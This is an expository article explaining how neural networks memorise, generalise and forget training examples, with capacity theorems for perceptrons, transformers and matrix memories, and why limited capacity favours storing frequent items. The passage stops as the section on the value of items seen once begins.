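# Which training examples a neural network memorises when its capacity is limited

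## What it means for a network to memorise, generalise or forget

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training adjusts them until the function performs a useful task on a set of examples, such as naming the object in a photograph or continuing a sentence. The trained network keeps no copy of the examples, so any information it retains from them is in its parameters. Researchers use "memorisation" for the storage of information about particular examples, such as the digits of one person's phone number, beyond anything that follows from knowing where the examples came from. In generalisation, the parameters store information about the source of the data, such as how English spelling works or what cats look like, which also helps with examples outside the training data.

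Much of the research concerns language models, the networks behind chatbots. They take in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In the main stage of training, they learn to assign a probability to every token that could come next, given the tokens so far. A language model's training loss measures how poor these predictions are. It is the average, over all positions in the text, of minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. The gradient of the loss gives, for every parameter, the direction and rate at which the loss would change if that parameter changed slightly. The training program moves all the parameters a small distance in the direction that lowers the loss, then repeats the process with the next batch of text. Each such move is a gradient update, and each presentation of an item during training is an exposure. All items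 share one set of parameters, so an update for one passage also alters the model's predictions for others. Interference occurs when the update damages what the network has stored about those other passages.

### More text than room

A network's capacity is the largest amount of information about its data, in bits, that it can store after a given kind of training. One bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question with even odds. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured a capacity of about 3.6 bits per parameter for small models of the GPT type. They also point to a model with 8 billion parameters that was trained on 15 trillion tokens. If the measurement carries over to this larger model, it can hold about 29 billion bits, or one bit for every 500 tokens, which is about a page of text. General knowledge of language has to fit into the same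 space, so the model can keep very few of the details particular to any page, and the question is which ones it keeps.

### One phone number, three measures

Suppose a rowing club posted the notice "The key to the boathouse is with Marta Oduya, phone 417 3926" on its website, and the page ended up in a model's training set. Whether the model has memorised the notice depends on what we measure.

The most direct test of memorisation is to give the model the opening of a training passage and check whether it produces the rest. In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) call a string *s* extractable with *k* tokens of context if the training data contain some *k*-token string *p* followed directly by *s*, and the model produces *s* when given *p*. They use greedy decoding, in which the model outputs its most likely token at every step. The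 phone number is extractable if the model produces "417 3926" when given the words up to "phone". In practice seven digits would be too short a target; Carlini and colleagues require an exact match over 50 tokens, about 25 words.

A pass-or-fail test can miss information that a model has stored. If the model ranks a wrong first digit slightly above the right one, greedy decoding picks the wrong digit and the number fails, however much of it the parameters hold. Surrounding text can also change the result, so *Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?* (2026) scores the probability of the same ending twice, once after the opening alone and once with more context around it. A model can store much more of a text than it outputs. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) tested Meta's Llama 3.1 70B on *The Da Vinci Code*. The model gave passages covering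 68.5% of the book a higher probability than anything in the new prose of a later book by the same author, which was published too late to be in the training data. Only 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* would come out word for word within 100,000 attempts.

Counterfactual memorisation compares models that saw an item with models that did not. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, define it for a training item *x* as

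mem(*x*) = average performance on *x* of models trained with *x* − average performance on *x* of models trained without *x*

where performance is the share of tokens that the model's top guess gets right. The definition adapts one that Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, had given for the labels of images and other classified data. Nobody needs to retrain a model for each item. Zhang and colleagues trained 400 models on each of three text collections, every model on a random quarter of the documents, so that roughly 100 models had seen any given document and 300 had not.

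Suppose the boathouse notice is 20 tokens long. Models trained on it get 19 tokens right, while models trained without it get 11, because "the key to the boathouse" is easy to guess but the name and the digits are not. The notice's counterfactual score is 0.95 − 0.55 = 0.40. If fifty other sites had copied the notice, the score would drop to about zero, since a model trained without one copy would still see the others. The measure therefore ranks rare and common items quite differently from extractability. The score describes a training procedure and a dataset, so a single finished model does not have one. Carlini and colleagues did not use the measure because it requires hundreds of training runs, which is infeasible for large models.

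The remaining measure counts the bits a model has stored about a string. If a model gives a string the probability *p*, a compression program that uses the model's predictions can encode the string in about −log₂ *p* bits. This is the string's code length, and it is shorter for likelier strings. Someone who has never seen the notice has at best a one in ten chance of guessing each digit of the seven-digit number, so the code length without the model is 7 × log₂ 10, or about 23.3 bits. If the trained model gives the whole number a probability of one half, the code length falls to 1 bit, which means the model has stored 22.3 bits about the number. A model that gave the number a probability of only one in a thousand would still have stored about 13 bits, though it might well fail the extraction test.

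"Without the model" needs a baseline, and Morris and colleagues use a reference model that stands for general knowledge of the source. In their estimate

stored bits = −log₂ *p*(reference) − (−log₂ of whichever is larger, *p*(reference) or *p*(model))

so that the result never falls below zero. With artificial random data the true distribution can serve as the reference. With real text they take a larger model trained on a wider collection that includes the smaller model's training data. That choice has a catch. The larger model may have stored Marta Oduya's number as well, in which case the baseline shrinks and the estimate for the smaller model comes out too low.

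Bits suit a question about limited capacity because they can be added across training examples and compared with that capacity, whereas percentages of extractable passages cannot. Morris and colleagues prove that, for independent items, the sum of the bits stored about each item is at most the number the model stores about the whole dataset, which is at most the number its parameters can hold.

### When a correct answer is not a memory

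Morris and colleagues give the example of a training text that asks for 2 to the power 100 and answers 1267650600228229401496703205376. A model that can multiply will produce these 31 digits whether or not it ever saw them. The extraction test counts the answer as a success. The counterfactual score is close to zero, because models trained without the text get the answer right too, and so is the number of stored bits, provided that the reference model can do the sum. With a reference that cannot, the same answer would look like 103 bits of memorisation. (The number stands on so many web pages that a real model may well have it by heart. The output alone cannot settle which.)

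Ordinary prose raises the same difficulty on a smaller scale. Carlini and colleagues gave their test passages to a GPT-2 model that had trained on a different collection, and it completed about 6% of them exactly. A model of similar size that had trained on the passages completed 40%. The passages GPT-2 completed were mostly number sequences, repeated tokens and stock phrases. Both collections came from the internet, though, so GPT-2 may have trained on some of the same text.

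For a cleaner comparison, Cooper and colleagues tested OLMo 2 32B, a model whose training data are public, on 5,000 Wikipedia passages from before its training cutoff and 5,000 from articles dated after it. The model correctly predicted the next 10 tokens for 7.5% of the older passages and about 1.8% of the newer ones, so roughly a quarter of the apparent memorisation was ordinary predictability. At 50 tokens the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%, and the 0.04% came from a single passage that turned out to be in the training data. Long exact matches are therefore good evidence of memorisation, but short ones are weak evidence unless someone has run the same test on unseen text.

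### Forgetting

A network forgets an example when it loses a trace of it that some measure had detected, so whether an example counts as forgotten depends on the measure. *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting during Deep Neural Network Learning* (2018) counts a forgetting event whenever an image classifier gets a training example wrong after getting it right. In MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, 91.7% of examples had no forgetting events in any of five training runs, compared with 31.3% in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. *Measuring Forgetting of Memorized Training Examples* (Jagielski, Thakkar and colleagues, 2022) instead tests whether privacy attacks on an example become less successful as training moves on to other data. In research on networks that learn several tasks in turn, forgetting means the decline of an old skill while the network learns a new one. *Not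 All Forgetting Is Equal* (2026) warns against confusing this with the repeated forgetting and relearning of single examples within one training run.

A network can stop recalling information that it still stores. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on the biographies of two groups of invented people until it recalled every fact, then trained it further on new people only. When the new answers overlapped with those of just one group, recall of the other group's facts collapsed. Recall then partly recovered, although the model never saw those facts again, so the facts must have survived the collapse. It later declined for good. Palit and colleagues attribute the collapse to mild interference, in which updates for the new facts push the internal states of all similar items in one common direction, hiding the old answers but leaving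 the differences between them mostly intact. The lasting loss comes from slower changes that are specific to single facts.

*Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (Luo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar gap in a model trained on an artificial grammar. After training switched to sentences that used only some of the grammar's rules, the model soon stopped using the other rules in its output, but it lost the ability to interpret them in its input only after orders of magnitude more training. So if a model no longer completes the boathouse notice, it may have lost the digits, or it may still store them but fail to produce them.

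### Common items and the long tail

An item's relative frequency is its share of all exposures in training, and in real data these shares are very unequal. In a million words of American English, "the" occurs about 70,000 times, "of" 36,000 and "and" 29,000. A Zipfian distribution is an idealised version of this pattern, in which the item of rank *k* appears with probability proportional to 1/*k*, or to some other power of *k*. The frequencies of names are similarly unequal. In *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026) counted countries in the training text of OLMo 2 and found China 441 million times and Luxembourg 6.8 million times. Less well-known items can be far rarer than Luxembourg, such as the rowing club's notice, which occurs once.

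The many items that each appear once or a few times make up the long tail. Feldman gives an example with 50,000 possible items in Zipfian proportions and a training set of 50,000 draws. About 17% of the draws are items that occur only once. The formula implies that the most common item appears about 4,400 times, about 8,500 items appear exactly once, and about 37,000 never appear. Feldman's items stand for subtypes within a category, such as one species of bird photographed from one angle, so a collection with thousands of bird pictures can have only one example of many subtypes. A single example gives a network with limited capacity little information about a subtype.

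### Random labels, and what networks learn first

The modern debate about memorisation started with an experiment in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016), which trained standard image networks after replacing the correct label of every training picture with a random one. The labels then had no connection to the pictures, so a network could only get them right by storing them. On CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training pictures in ten classes, a network with 1.65 million parameters reached 100% on the random labels and 9.78% on new pictures, which is chance. With the true labels, the same network also reached 100% in training, but 86% to 89% on new pictures. On ImageNet, a collection of more than a million pictures in 1,000 classes, a larger network got 95.20% of the random labels right without any adjustment to the training settings.

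This was hard to reconcile with the classical view that a model flexible enough to fit arbitrary data offers no assurance about new data. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains that if training had in effect confined the networks to simple functions, they would have failed to fit the random labels, so a lack of complicated functions cannot explain why they do well on real ones. The essay *Memorization vs. generalization in deep learning* rightly adds that the experiment does not disprove the classical bounds, which are guarantees that turned out to be much looser than they could be.

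Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) argued in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* that networks do not treat real data this way, as a list to store. They trained a network 100 times, each time from a different random starting point and for a single pass through the data. With real pictures, the network classified many examples correctly in nearly every run and others wrongly in nearly every run, as one would expect if the easy examples fit a pattern that the network picks up early. With random noise in place of pictures, examples differed only about as much as chance would predict. When between 20% and 80% of the labels were randomised, the network learned the shared pattern before the exceptions. Its accuracy on held-out pictures peaked before it had fitted its training set, then fell as it fitted the false labels.

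Gradient updates plausibly explain this. The *Memorization vs. generalization* essay explains that when thousands of pictures share a pattern, each of them pushes the network's weights in the same direction. A false label on one picture pushes the weights only when the network trains on that picture.

The networks in both experiments had enough capacity to fit all their training data. The random labels of CIFAR-10 contain 50,000 × log₂ 10, or about 166,000 bits, which is a tenth of a bit per parameter for the network with 1.65 million parameters. Arpit and colleagues did find that when they added training examples without enlarging the network, the time needed to fit them all grew much faster for noisy data than for real data. They also note that with enough noise, the network must eventually fail to fit the data. The order of learning they describe is for a network that eventually fits every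 example, which a language model with one bit of capacity per page of training text cannot do.

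## Theory: how much fits into a given number of parameters and dimensions

### The counting bound

A network with *P* parameters of *b* bits each has at most 2^(*bP*) different settings. Reproducing two different datasets exactly takes two different settings, so the parameters can distinguish at most 2^(*bP*) datasets and store at most *bP* bits about the training data. This bound holds for any network architecture and training method.

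Suppose a network has to give the right seven-digit phone number for each of *N* names, and the numbers are random. Each number contains 23.3 bits of information, so a network with *P* parameters of *b* bits each needs *bP* ≥ 23.3*N*. A million parameters of 16 bits each can therefore hold at most about 688,000 phone numbers. Networks may not reach this limit. Morris and colleagues measured 3.6 bits per parameter, well below the 16 or 32 bits that a parameter usually occupies.

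### Two patterns per weight

The oldest exact result concerns the perceptron, a network with a single layer. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the products, and outputs "yes" if the sum is positive and "no" otherwise. A large perceptron can memorise random yes-or-no labels for about two random patterns per weight. Each label is one bit, so the capacity is about two bits per weight. Thomas Cover found this figure in 1965 using geometry, and Elizabeth Gardner found it again in the late 1980s using methods from statistical physics.

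Cover counted the labellings that a perceptron can produce. Each pattern is a point in *P*-dimensional space, and the perceptron separates "yes" from "no" with a flat boundary through the origin. Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, builds up the count one point at a time. Let *C*(*N*, *P*) be the number of labellings of *N* points that some boundary can produce. When one more point arrives, each of these labellings extends to it in at least one way. It extends in both ways if a boundary that produces it can pass exactly through the new point, since a tiny tilt then puts the point on either side. Forcing the boundary through a given point uses up one dimension, so *C*(*N*, *P* − 1) labellings have this freedom. Hence

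*C*(*N* + 1, *P*) = *C*(*N*, *P*) + *C*(*N*, *P* − 1)

and working back to a single point gives

*C*(*N*, *P*) = 2 × [(*N*−1 choose 0) + (*N*−1 choose 1) + … + (*N*−1 choose *P*−1)]

There are 2^*N* labellings in all. The share that the perceptron can produce equals the chance that *N* − 1 tosses of a fair coin give fewer than *P* heads. When *N* = 2*P*, exactly one of heads and tails comes up fewer than *P* times in the 2*P* − 1 tosses, so the chance is one half. In large networks, the share falls sharply around this point. A perceptron with 1,000 weights can produce about 99% of the labellings of 1,900 patterns, but only about 1.5% of those of 2,100.

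Gardner instead calculated what fraction of all possible weight settings classifies every labelled pattern correctly. According to *On the capacity of neural networks* (2022), when a perceptron has few patterns to store relative to its size, the region of working settings is large and the settings in it have little in common. As the number of patterns grows, the region shrinks and the remaining settings become more alike, until they coincide at the capacity. The method also covers perceptrons that must classify each pattern with some margin, and *Pseudo quantum advantages in perceptron storage capacity* (2025) points out that it gives Cover's value of two when the margin is zero. The region of working settings is convex, meaning that it has no dents or separate pieces, so good training algorithms can reach the capacity in this simple network, according to *The space of interactions in neural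 networks* (1989).

Both calculations allow weights of unlimited precision, so the counting bound does not apply to them. It does apply if each weight can only be +1 or −1, and *P* weights can then store at most *P* labels. The actual capacity is about 0.833 labels per weight. Krauth and Mézard predicted this figure in 1989 with a non-rigorous method, but the proof was not complete until 2026. Ding and Sun proved that the capacity is at least this large, and Huang (2024), in *Capacity threshold for the Ising perceptron*, proved that it is no larger, but both proofs relied on numerical conditions. Shmalo (2026), in *The storage capacity of the Ising perceptron*, verified the conditions that were still outstanding. *Strong freezing in binary perceptron models* (2026) links the long delay to the loss of convexity. The first bit of each weight therefore gives a perceptron about 0.83 bits of storage,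 and all further precision adds less than 1.2 bits.

These figures are for random patterns. *Storage of correlated patterns in a perceptron* finds that the capacity can fall below two when similar patterns need different outputs. Two nearly identical notices with different phone numbers would be harder to store together than two unrelated ones.

### More items than parameters

With more layers, a network can store more items than it has parameters. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2021) proved in *On the Optimal Memorization Power of ReLU Neural Networks* that about √*N* parameters are enough to memorise *N* labelled points, ignoring logarithmic factors. Their networks consist of ReLU neurons, which output a weighted sum of their inputs if it is positive and zero otherwise.

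The first layers of the construction project all the points onto a line, keeping any two at least two units apart. The next layers divide the line into about √*N* stretches with about √*N* points each. For each stretch, the weights include two enormous whole numbers. One strings together the positions of its points, and the other strings together their labels in the same order. Given an input, the network selects the two numbers for its stretch. A long chain of layers then reads the positions out of the first number, a few bits at a time, and compares each with the input. When one matches, the network outputs the corresponding bits of the second number. The network is only 12 neurons wide, but about √*N* layers deep.

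A million yes-or-no labels would then take on the order of 1,000 parameters with on the order of 1,000 bits each, which gives the million bits that the counting bound requires. Vardi and colleagues also show that, for any ε between 0 and ½, *N*^(1−ε) parameters suffice if each has about *N*^ε bits, and that this is optimal up to logarithmic factors. Extra precision beyond ε = ½ doesn't help, because an older theorem shows that ReLU networks need at least about √*N* parameters. With 16-bit parameters, a million labels need at least 62,500 parameters.

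The points must also lie a minimum distance apart. If they can be arbitrarily close together, some sets of *N* points need at least (*N* − 1)/2 parameters, whatever the precision.

Kajitsuka and Sato (2024), in *On the Optimal Memorization Capacity of Transformers*, extended the result to transformers, the networks behind today's language models. A transformer alternates between attention layers, which move information between positions in the text, and MLPs (multilayer perceptrons), which process each position separately. The same token can need different continuations in different texts, so the network must identify the whole sequence before it can look up a label. In Kajitsuka and Sato's construction, an MLP turns each token into a number such that every training sequence has a different average. A single attention layer computes this average, and the look-up of Vardi and colleagues takes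 it as input. About √*N* parameters are enough to store one label for each of *N* sequences, almost regardless of their length. If each of the *n* positions in every sequence has its own label, about √(*nN*) parameters are enough. The precision must again grow, to about √*N* bits per parameter for one label per sequence, so the total is again about *N* bits.

### Many facts in one matrix

Width limits how much a transformer can store, as does the number of parameters. A transformer represents each token by a vector of *d* numbers and passes vectors of the same width from layer to layer. It can keep items apart by giving them vectors with little or no overlap, where overlap is the sum of the products of matching coordinates and is zero for perpendicular vectors. At most *d* vectors in *d* dimensions can all be perpendicular to one another, but if small overlaps are acceptable, the number grows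 exponentially with *d*. This follows from the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma (1984), under which any *k* points can be mapped into a number of dimensions proportional to log *k* with little change in the distances between them.

*Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) proves that 6 log₂ *k* coordinates are enough for *k* vectors of +1s and −1s in which no two overlap by more than three quarters of a vector's overlap with itself. Vectors drawn at random have this property with positive probability, so such a set exists. For example, 72 coordinates are enough for 4,096 vectors, and 120 are enough for a million.

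Vectors that nearly avoid each other let one matrix hold many facts at once. Suppose fact *i* links a question vector *q*ᵢ to an answer vector *a*ᵢ, all of length one. The outer product of the two is a *d* × *d* matrix whose entry in row *r* and column *c* is coordinate *r* of *a*ᵢ times coordinate *c* of *q*ᵢ. Multiplying this matrix by *q*ᵢ returns *a*ᵢ. To store *N* facts, add up their outer products to make a single matrix *W*. Asking question *j* then gives

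*W q*ⱼ = *a*ⱼ + the sum over all other facts *i* of (*q*ᵢ · *q*ⱼ) *a*ᵢ

The sum on the right is cross-talk, which mixes in every other answer in proportion to how much that answer's question overlaps with the one asked. The network then picks the answer vector that overlaps most with the result. The right answer scores about 1. For random vectors, each other fact moves a wrong answer's score up or down at random by about 1/*d*, for a total of about √*N*/*d*. With a width of 1,000, *W* has a million parameters. With 10,000 facts, wrong answers typically score within 0.1 of zero, and the highest scores about 0.4. With 100,000 facts, the highest wrong answer scores about 1.4, above the right answer, so recall fails.

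*Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* (Nichani, Lee and Bietti, 2024) turns this rough calculation into a theorem. With fixed random embeddings and a different answer for every question, the matrix can store *N* facts as long as *d*² exceeds *N* by a logarithmic factor, so its capacity is nearly proportional to its number of parameters. Perpendicular embeddings would remove the cross-talk, but then the matrix could store only *d* facts, because at most *d* question embeddings can be perpendicular to each other in *d* dimensions.

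An MLP can suppress cross-talk further. In Nichani and colleagues' construction, the MLP's neurons in effect raise each overlap between questions to a power. Cubing, for example, shrinks an overlap of 0.1 to 0.001 but leaves a question's overlap with itself at 1. An MLP with *m* hidden neurons can store about *md* facts this way, so its capacity is again proportional to its number of parameters.

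They then built a one-layer transformer that receives a subject and a relation, such as "France" and "capital", among irrelevant tokens, and must output the answer. It succeeds if either the attention layer or the MLP has about as many parameters as there are facts, provided that the attention layer is large enough to pick out the subject and the relation. In experiments with networks of many shapes, the maximum number of facts that such transformers could learn with 99% accuracy grew in proportion to their total number of parameters. Unlike the square-root constructions, the basic matrix memory needs only a slowly growing number of bits per parameter, and it comes within logarithmic factors of the counting bound.

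### Moving the facts into the embeddings

Nichani and colleagues kept the embeddings fixed because the whole network shares them, so they cannot be rearranged to suit any one memory. Ravfogel and colleagues examine what becomes possible when training can adjust the embeddings. They consider *N* subjects and *R* relations, such as birthplace or occupation. Every relation uses the same *N* possible answers and randomly assigns a different one to each subject.

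Their construction stores the facts in the subjects' embeddings. Each possible answer has a code of 6 log₂ *N* coordinates, all +1 or −1, from the nearly perpendicular set described above. A subject's embedding consists of *R* blocks followed by a spare coordinate set to zero, and block *j* is the code of the answer to relation *j*. For a person, the blocks might encode a birthplace, an occupation and a native language. The embedding of relation *j* has zeros in all the blocks and the number *j* in the spare coordinate.

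For each question, the attention layer adds the two vectors, so the result contains all *R* answers and the number *j* of the relation in question. The MLP then selects the block for that relation. For each block ℓ, it computes 2|*j* − ℓ|, which is zero for the right block and at least 2 for every other, and subtracts this from the inputs of the ReLU neurons that copy the block. The entries of the code are all +1 or −1, so subtracting 2 or more leaves no positive inputs, and the neurons for the wrong blocks output zero. The right block passes through unchanged, and the network outputs the answer with the matching code.

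For *N* subjects and *R* relations, the embedding needs 6*R* log₂ *N* + 1 coordinates. With 4,096 subjects and 16 relations, that is 1,153, and doubling the number of subjects adds only 96. The MLP's width also grows only in proportion to *R* log *N*. The network therefore looks much smaller than a memory whose parameter count must grow in proportion to *NR*.

But the table of embeddings has a row for every subject, which in this example makes 4,096 × 1,153 entries, or about 4.7 million, each storing about one bit. The facts, 16 random one-to-one pairings of 4,096 subjects with 4,096 answers, contain about 692,000 bits. Ravfogel and colleagues acknowledge that the total parameter count is similar to that of earlier constructions. The advantage is in computation, because the network reads only the table rows it needs but uses the MLP's weights for every token.

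They also prove a counting bound that includes the table, for questions that chain two or more relations, such as "Who is the mother of the wife of *x*?" If the attention layers and MLPs hold *W* bits in total and each embedding holds *D* bits, a network that answers all such questions in one pass must satisfy

*W* + *ND* + *RD* ≥ (*R* − 1) *N* log₂(*N*/*e*)

where *e* is about 2.718. *W* can be small only if *ND*, the size of the subject table, is large.

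Trained networks do use the table in this way. Ravfogel and colleagues trained one-layer transformers on 4,096 subjects and up to 16 relations, either training the embeddings or freezing the input embeddings at their random starting values. With 16 relations, the networks with trained embeddings reached perfect recall at a width of 128, while those with frozen embeddings needed 512. The required width grew logarithmically with the number of subjects when the embeddings were trained, and as a power of that number when they were frozen.

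Learned embeddings apparently made better use of the parameters, as well as changing where the facts were stored. At a width of 128, the network with learned embeddings has about 1.2 million trainable parameters in its input table, output table and MLP. At a width of 512, the frozen network has about 4.2 million in its output table and MLP. The ratio is rough because the experiment tried no width between 256 and 512.

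In another test, the researchers froze a trained network, drew new random facts, and calculated subject embeddings that would encode them. Without further training, the MLP answered questions about the new facts with substantial accuracy. In networks trained with frozen embeddings, accuracy was near chance. So when training could adjust the embeddings, the embedding table stored the particular facts, and the MLP learned a general procedure for selecting among them.

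Networks that were too narrow often gave the right subject's answer to a different relation, such as an occupation instead of a birthplace. At a width of 48, a network with 16 relations answered 59% of the questions correctly, and 84% of its errors were of this kind. The correct answer typically ranked third among the 4,096 candidates, so the network still stored many bits about facts that it got wrong. A network with frozen embeddings and similar accuracy made this mistake in only 39% of its errors.

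A language model's embedding table has a row for every token, but no row for most people's names. Early layers have to assemble a vector for a name like "Marta Oduya" from its tokens, and the weights of those layers must hold whatever is particular to that person. At least for rare names, the table therefore does not avoid the limit on the other parameters. Ravfogel and colleagues found signs of this assembly in five language models. They trained linear probes, which are simple maps from a model's internal vectors to answers, on questions about well-known people. The average of one divided by the rank of the correct answer was 0.44 for probes on the input embeddings and 0.69 for those on the best later layer. This evidence is correlational, because the researchers did not intervene in the models to test whether they use the vectors as the probes do.

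### What training finds, and what it drops

A proof that some setting of the parameters stores *N* items does not guarantee that gradient updates will find that setting. Vardi and colleagues leave open whether ordinary training can reach their square-root solutions. Nichani and colleagues argue that training cannot reach them if the parameters have low precision, which makes those solutions a poor model of how a language model stores text. The sum of outer products is a more plausible model, because one gradient update on a simple loss produces exactly that matrix. But *Learning to Recall with Transformers Beyond Orthogonal Embeddings* (2026) reports that one-layer transformers trained by gradient descent reached storage proportional to their number of parameters only when the input sequences were short.

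The capacity theorems don't describe the order in which a network learns. Nichani and colleagues proved that a simplified transformer, trained on facts with many more subjects than relations, learns what kind of answer a relation calls for before it learns any particular answer. At that stage, it answers a question about the capital of France with a random capital. In an experiment with 16 subjects, 4 relations and 8 possible answers to each relation, the loss paused at log 8, the loss from guessing evenly among the eight answers, before it fell to zero. The image networks of Arpit and colleagues also learned shared patterns before individual examples.

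The theorems are also worst-case results. They give the network size needed to get every one of *N* arbitrary items right, and they treat the items as interchangeable. Real text has regularities, so it can take less capacity to store than random facts. If the items do not all fit, the counting bound determines how many bits must be lost, but not which items lose them. In a memory that adds up outer products with equal weight, each additional fact increases the cross-talk for all the others, so overloading it puts every fact at risk. Giving some outer products more weight would protect those facts at the expense of the rest. Which facts are protected matters only when some come up more often than others, or when errors on them are more serious.

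## Theory: which items are worth the room

A network that cannot store everything does best to store the most common items. A short calculation shows why, and how much storing each item helps.

### Filling the space in order of frequency

Suppose that every query concerns one of a fixed list of items. Item *i* comes up with probability *p*ᵢ, and its answer contains *H*ᵢ bits that no other item reveals. If the network has stored *m*ᵢ of these bits, the other *H*ᵢ − *m*ᵢ add to the loss each time the item comes up. The expected loss per query, in bits, is

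*L* = the sum over all items of *p*ᵢ (*H*ᵢ − *m*ᵢ)

The network can store at most *C* bits. Moving one bit of storage from item *j* to item *i* changes the loss by *p*ⱼ − *p*ᵢ, so the move lowers the loss whenever *i* is more common than *j*. The loss is therefore lowest when the network stores the most common item completely, then the next most common, and so on until it reaches capacity.

If 1,000 facts of 10 bits each are queried in Zipfian proportions (1/*k* for rank *k*), the most common fact accounts for 13.4% of queries and the 300th for 0.045%. A network with a capacity of 3,000 bits minimises its expected loss by storing the top 300 facts. These cover about 84% of queries, so the expected loss falls from 10 bits to 1.6. If the network instead spread its capacity evenly, every answer would lack 7 of its 10 bits, and it would guess right once in 128 queries. Doubling the capacity to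 6,000 bits and storing the top 600 facts raises the coverage only to about 93%.

The cut-off is sharp. The network stores the 300th fact completely and nothing of the 301st, which is almost as common. The threshold frequency in this example is about 0.045%, and doubling the capacity halves it. *Understanding LLM Behaviors via Compression* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found such thresholds in trained models too.

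The length of an answer does not affect its place in the order, because each missing bit adds to the loss separately. If a test instead counted only complete answers, completing item *i* would gain *p*ᵢ and use *H*ᵢ bits, so the order would follow *p*ᵢ/*H*ᵢ, and short answers would go before equally common long ones. If all items are equally common and equally long, the calculation gives no order.

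General patterns take up the same limited capacity as individual facts. Suppose a 10-bit rule gives the first bit of all 1,000 answers. The rule takes up as much room as one fact, but every fact then needs only 9 more bits. A capacity of 3,000 bits can then hold the rule and 332 facts, and the loss falls from 1.61 bits to 1.32. A bit used to store a pattern lowers the loss whenever any item that follows the pattern comes up, so widely shared patterns take priority over all but the most common items. Pan and colleagues describe the same order for text, with grammar first, then widely repeated facts, then rarer ones.

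They also prove a version of the allocation rule for a learner that knows the true distribution of the data and is limited only by its capacity of *C* bits. The items' frequencies follow a power law, with *p*ᵢ proportional to *i*^(−α) for some α above 1. Given the model, knowing the details of one item must reveal nothing more about any other, so the bits spent on different items add up. Each further bit about an item divides its remaining loss by a constant, much as each further binary digit of a measurement halves the rounding error.

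The first bits about an item then reduce the loss more than later ones, and the best allocation is less abrupt. It equalises the remaining loss multiplied by frequency across all items that get any space, since otherwise moving a bit from one item to another would lower the total loss. If each bit halves the loss, an item gets one bit more than an item half as common. Items below a threshold frequency still get nothing. The total remaining loss shrinks in proportion to *C*^(−(α−1)), so with α = 2, doubling the capacity halves the loss.

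### Which pairs a matrix memory loses

A real network stores many items in the same parameters, rather than each in its own compartment. So does a matrix memory, which adds up one weighted outer product for each question–answer pair. Only a pair's weight in the sum protects it from being lost. In *Scaling Laws for Associative Memories*, Cabannes, Dohmatob and Bietti (2023) calculated which pairs such a memory loses when the frequency of the question of rank *x* is proportional to *x*^(−α). They assumed that the embeddings are random and fixed, and that many questions can share an answer.

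If the pair of rank *x* has weight *q*(*x*), its right answer scores about *q*(*x*). A wrong answer collects a contribution from every question to which it is the right answer. Each contribution is that question's weight times its overlap with the question asked, which is about 1/√*d* in *d* dimensions, with a random sign. The contributions add up to about √(*Q*/*d*), where *Q* is the sum of the squared weights of those questions. So, up to constants and logarithmic factors, the memory loses a pair when

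*d* × *q*(*x*)² < *Q*

with *Q* taken for the strongest wrong answer. The outcome depends on how the weights relate to frequency:

| Weight of each pair | Pairs the memory keeps | Error when α = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal for all *N* pairs | All if *d* is above about *N*, hardly any if *d* is far below | Near zero or large |
| Proportional to frequency | About the *d*^(1/(2α)) most common | Proportional to *d*^(−1/4) |
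| Equal for the *d* most common, zero for the rest | About the *d* most common | Proportional to 1/*d* |

With a width of 10,000 and α = 2, weighting by frequency keeps about the 10 most common pairs, while the cut-off at rank *d* keeps about 10,000. Frequency weighting gives the most common pairs far more weight than they need, and the excess interferes with recall of the rest. Halving the error takes 16 times the width with frequency weights, but twice the width with the cut-off. Cabannes and colleagues prove that, for the worst-case pattern of shared answers between questions, no weighting improves on the cut-off by more than logarithmic factors. The best matrix memory therefore follows the allocation rule, storing the most common pairs at equal strength and leaving out the others.

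This memory has *d*² parameters but holds only about *d* pairs, whereas Nichani and colleagues fitted nearly *d*² facts into a matrix of the same size. Shared answers explain the difference. When every question has its own answer, interference from another pair is weakened by two small overlaps, one between the questions and one between the answers. When many questions share a wrong answer, their contributions to its score are weakened only by the overlap between questions. Trainable embeddings also raise the limit. In one experiment with 100 questions and 5 answers, a width of 2 was enough for perfect recall, because training could move each question's vector towards its answer's.

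Pairs can also be missing because they never appeared in training. With *T* training examples, the error of the best weighting is on the order of

*d*^(−(α−1)) + *T*^(−(1−1/α))

The first term comes from pairs the network has no room to store, and the second from pairs it has not yet seen. With α = 2, a million examples contain on the order of 1,000 different questions, so a width far above 1,000 gains little. *A Tale of Tails* (2024) extends the formula to data with a frequency cut-off, such as text generated by other models, and finds that the improvement tapers off.

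Training sets the weights indirectly, through gradient updates. Each update for a pair is roughly proportional to one minus the probability that the memory assigns to the right answer, so a pair's weight grows quickly at first and then more slowly. Training on one example at a time with large steps therefore gives common and rare pairs similar weights. A single update on a very large batch adds each pair in proportion to its frequency, which is the wasteful weighting. Adam, a common training method that rescales the update of each parameter, partly evens out the weights, and it lowered the error in the simulations.

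When a memory is too small for all the pairs, large steps store a rare pair after a single exposure but tend to overwrite older ones. Small steps preserve the older pairs but never give rare ones enough weight. Cabannes and colleagues found it useful to start with large steps, while there is free space, and reduce them later so that only very common pairs can still displace others. Two networks of the same size, trained on the same data, could therefore keep different numbers of rare items.

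### What an item seen once is worth

The allocation rule requires the true frequency of every item, but a learner has only a sample. An item that appears once in 50,000 examples might come up once in 20,000 future queries, or once in ten million. Feldman calculated the average value of memorising such an item.

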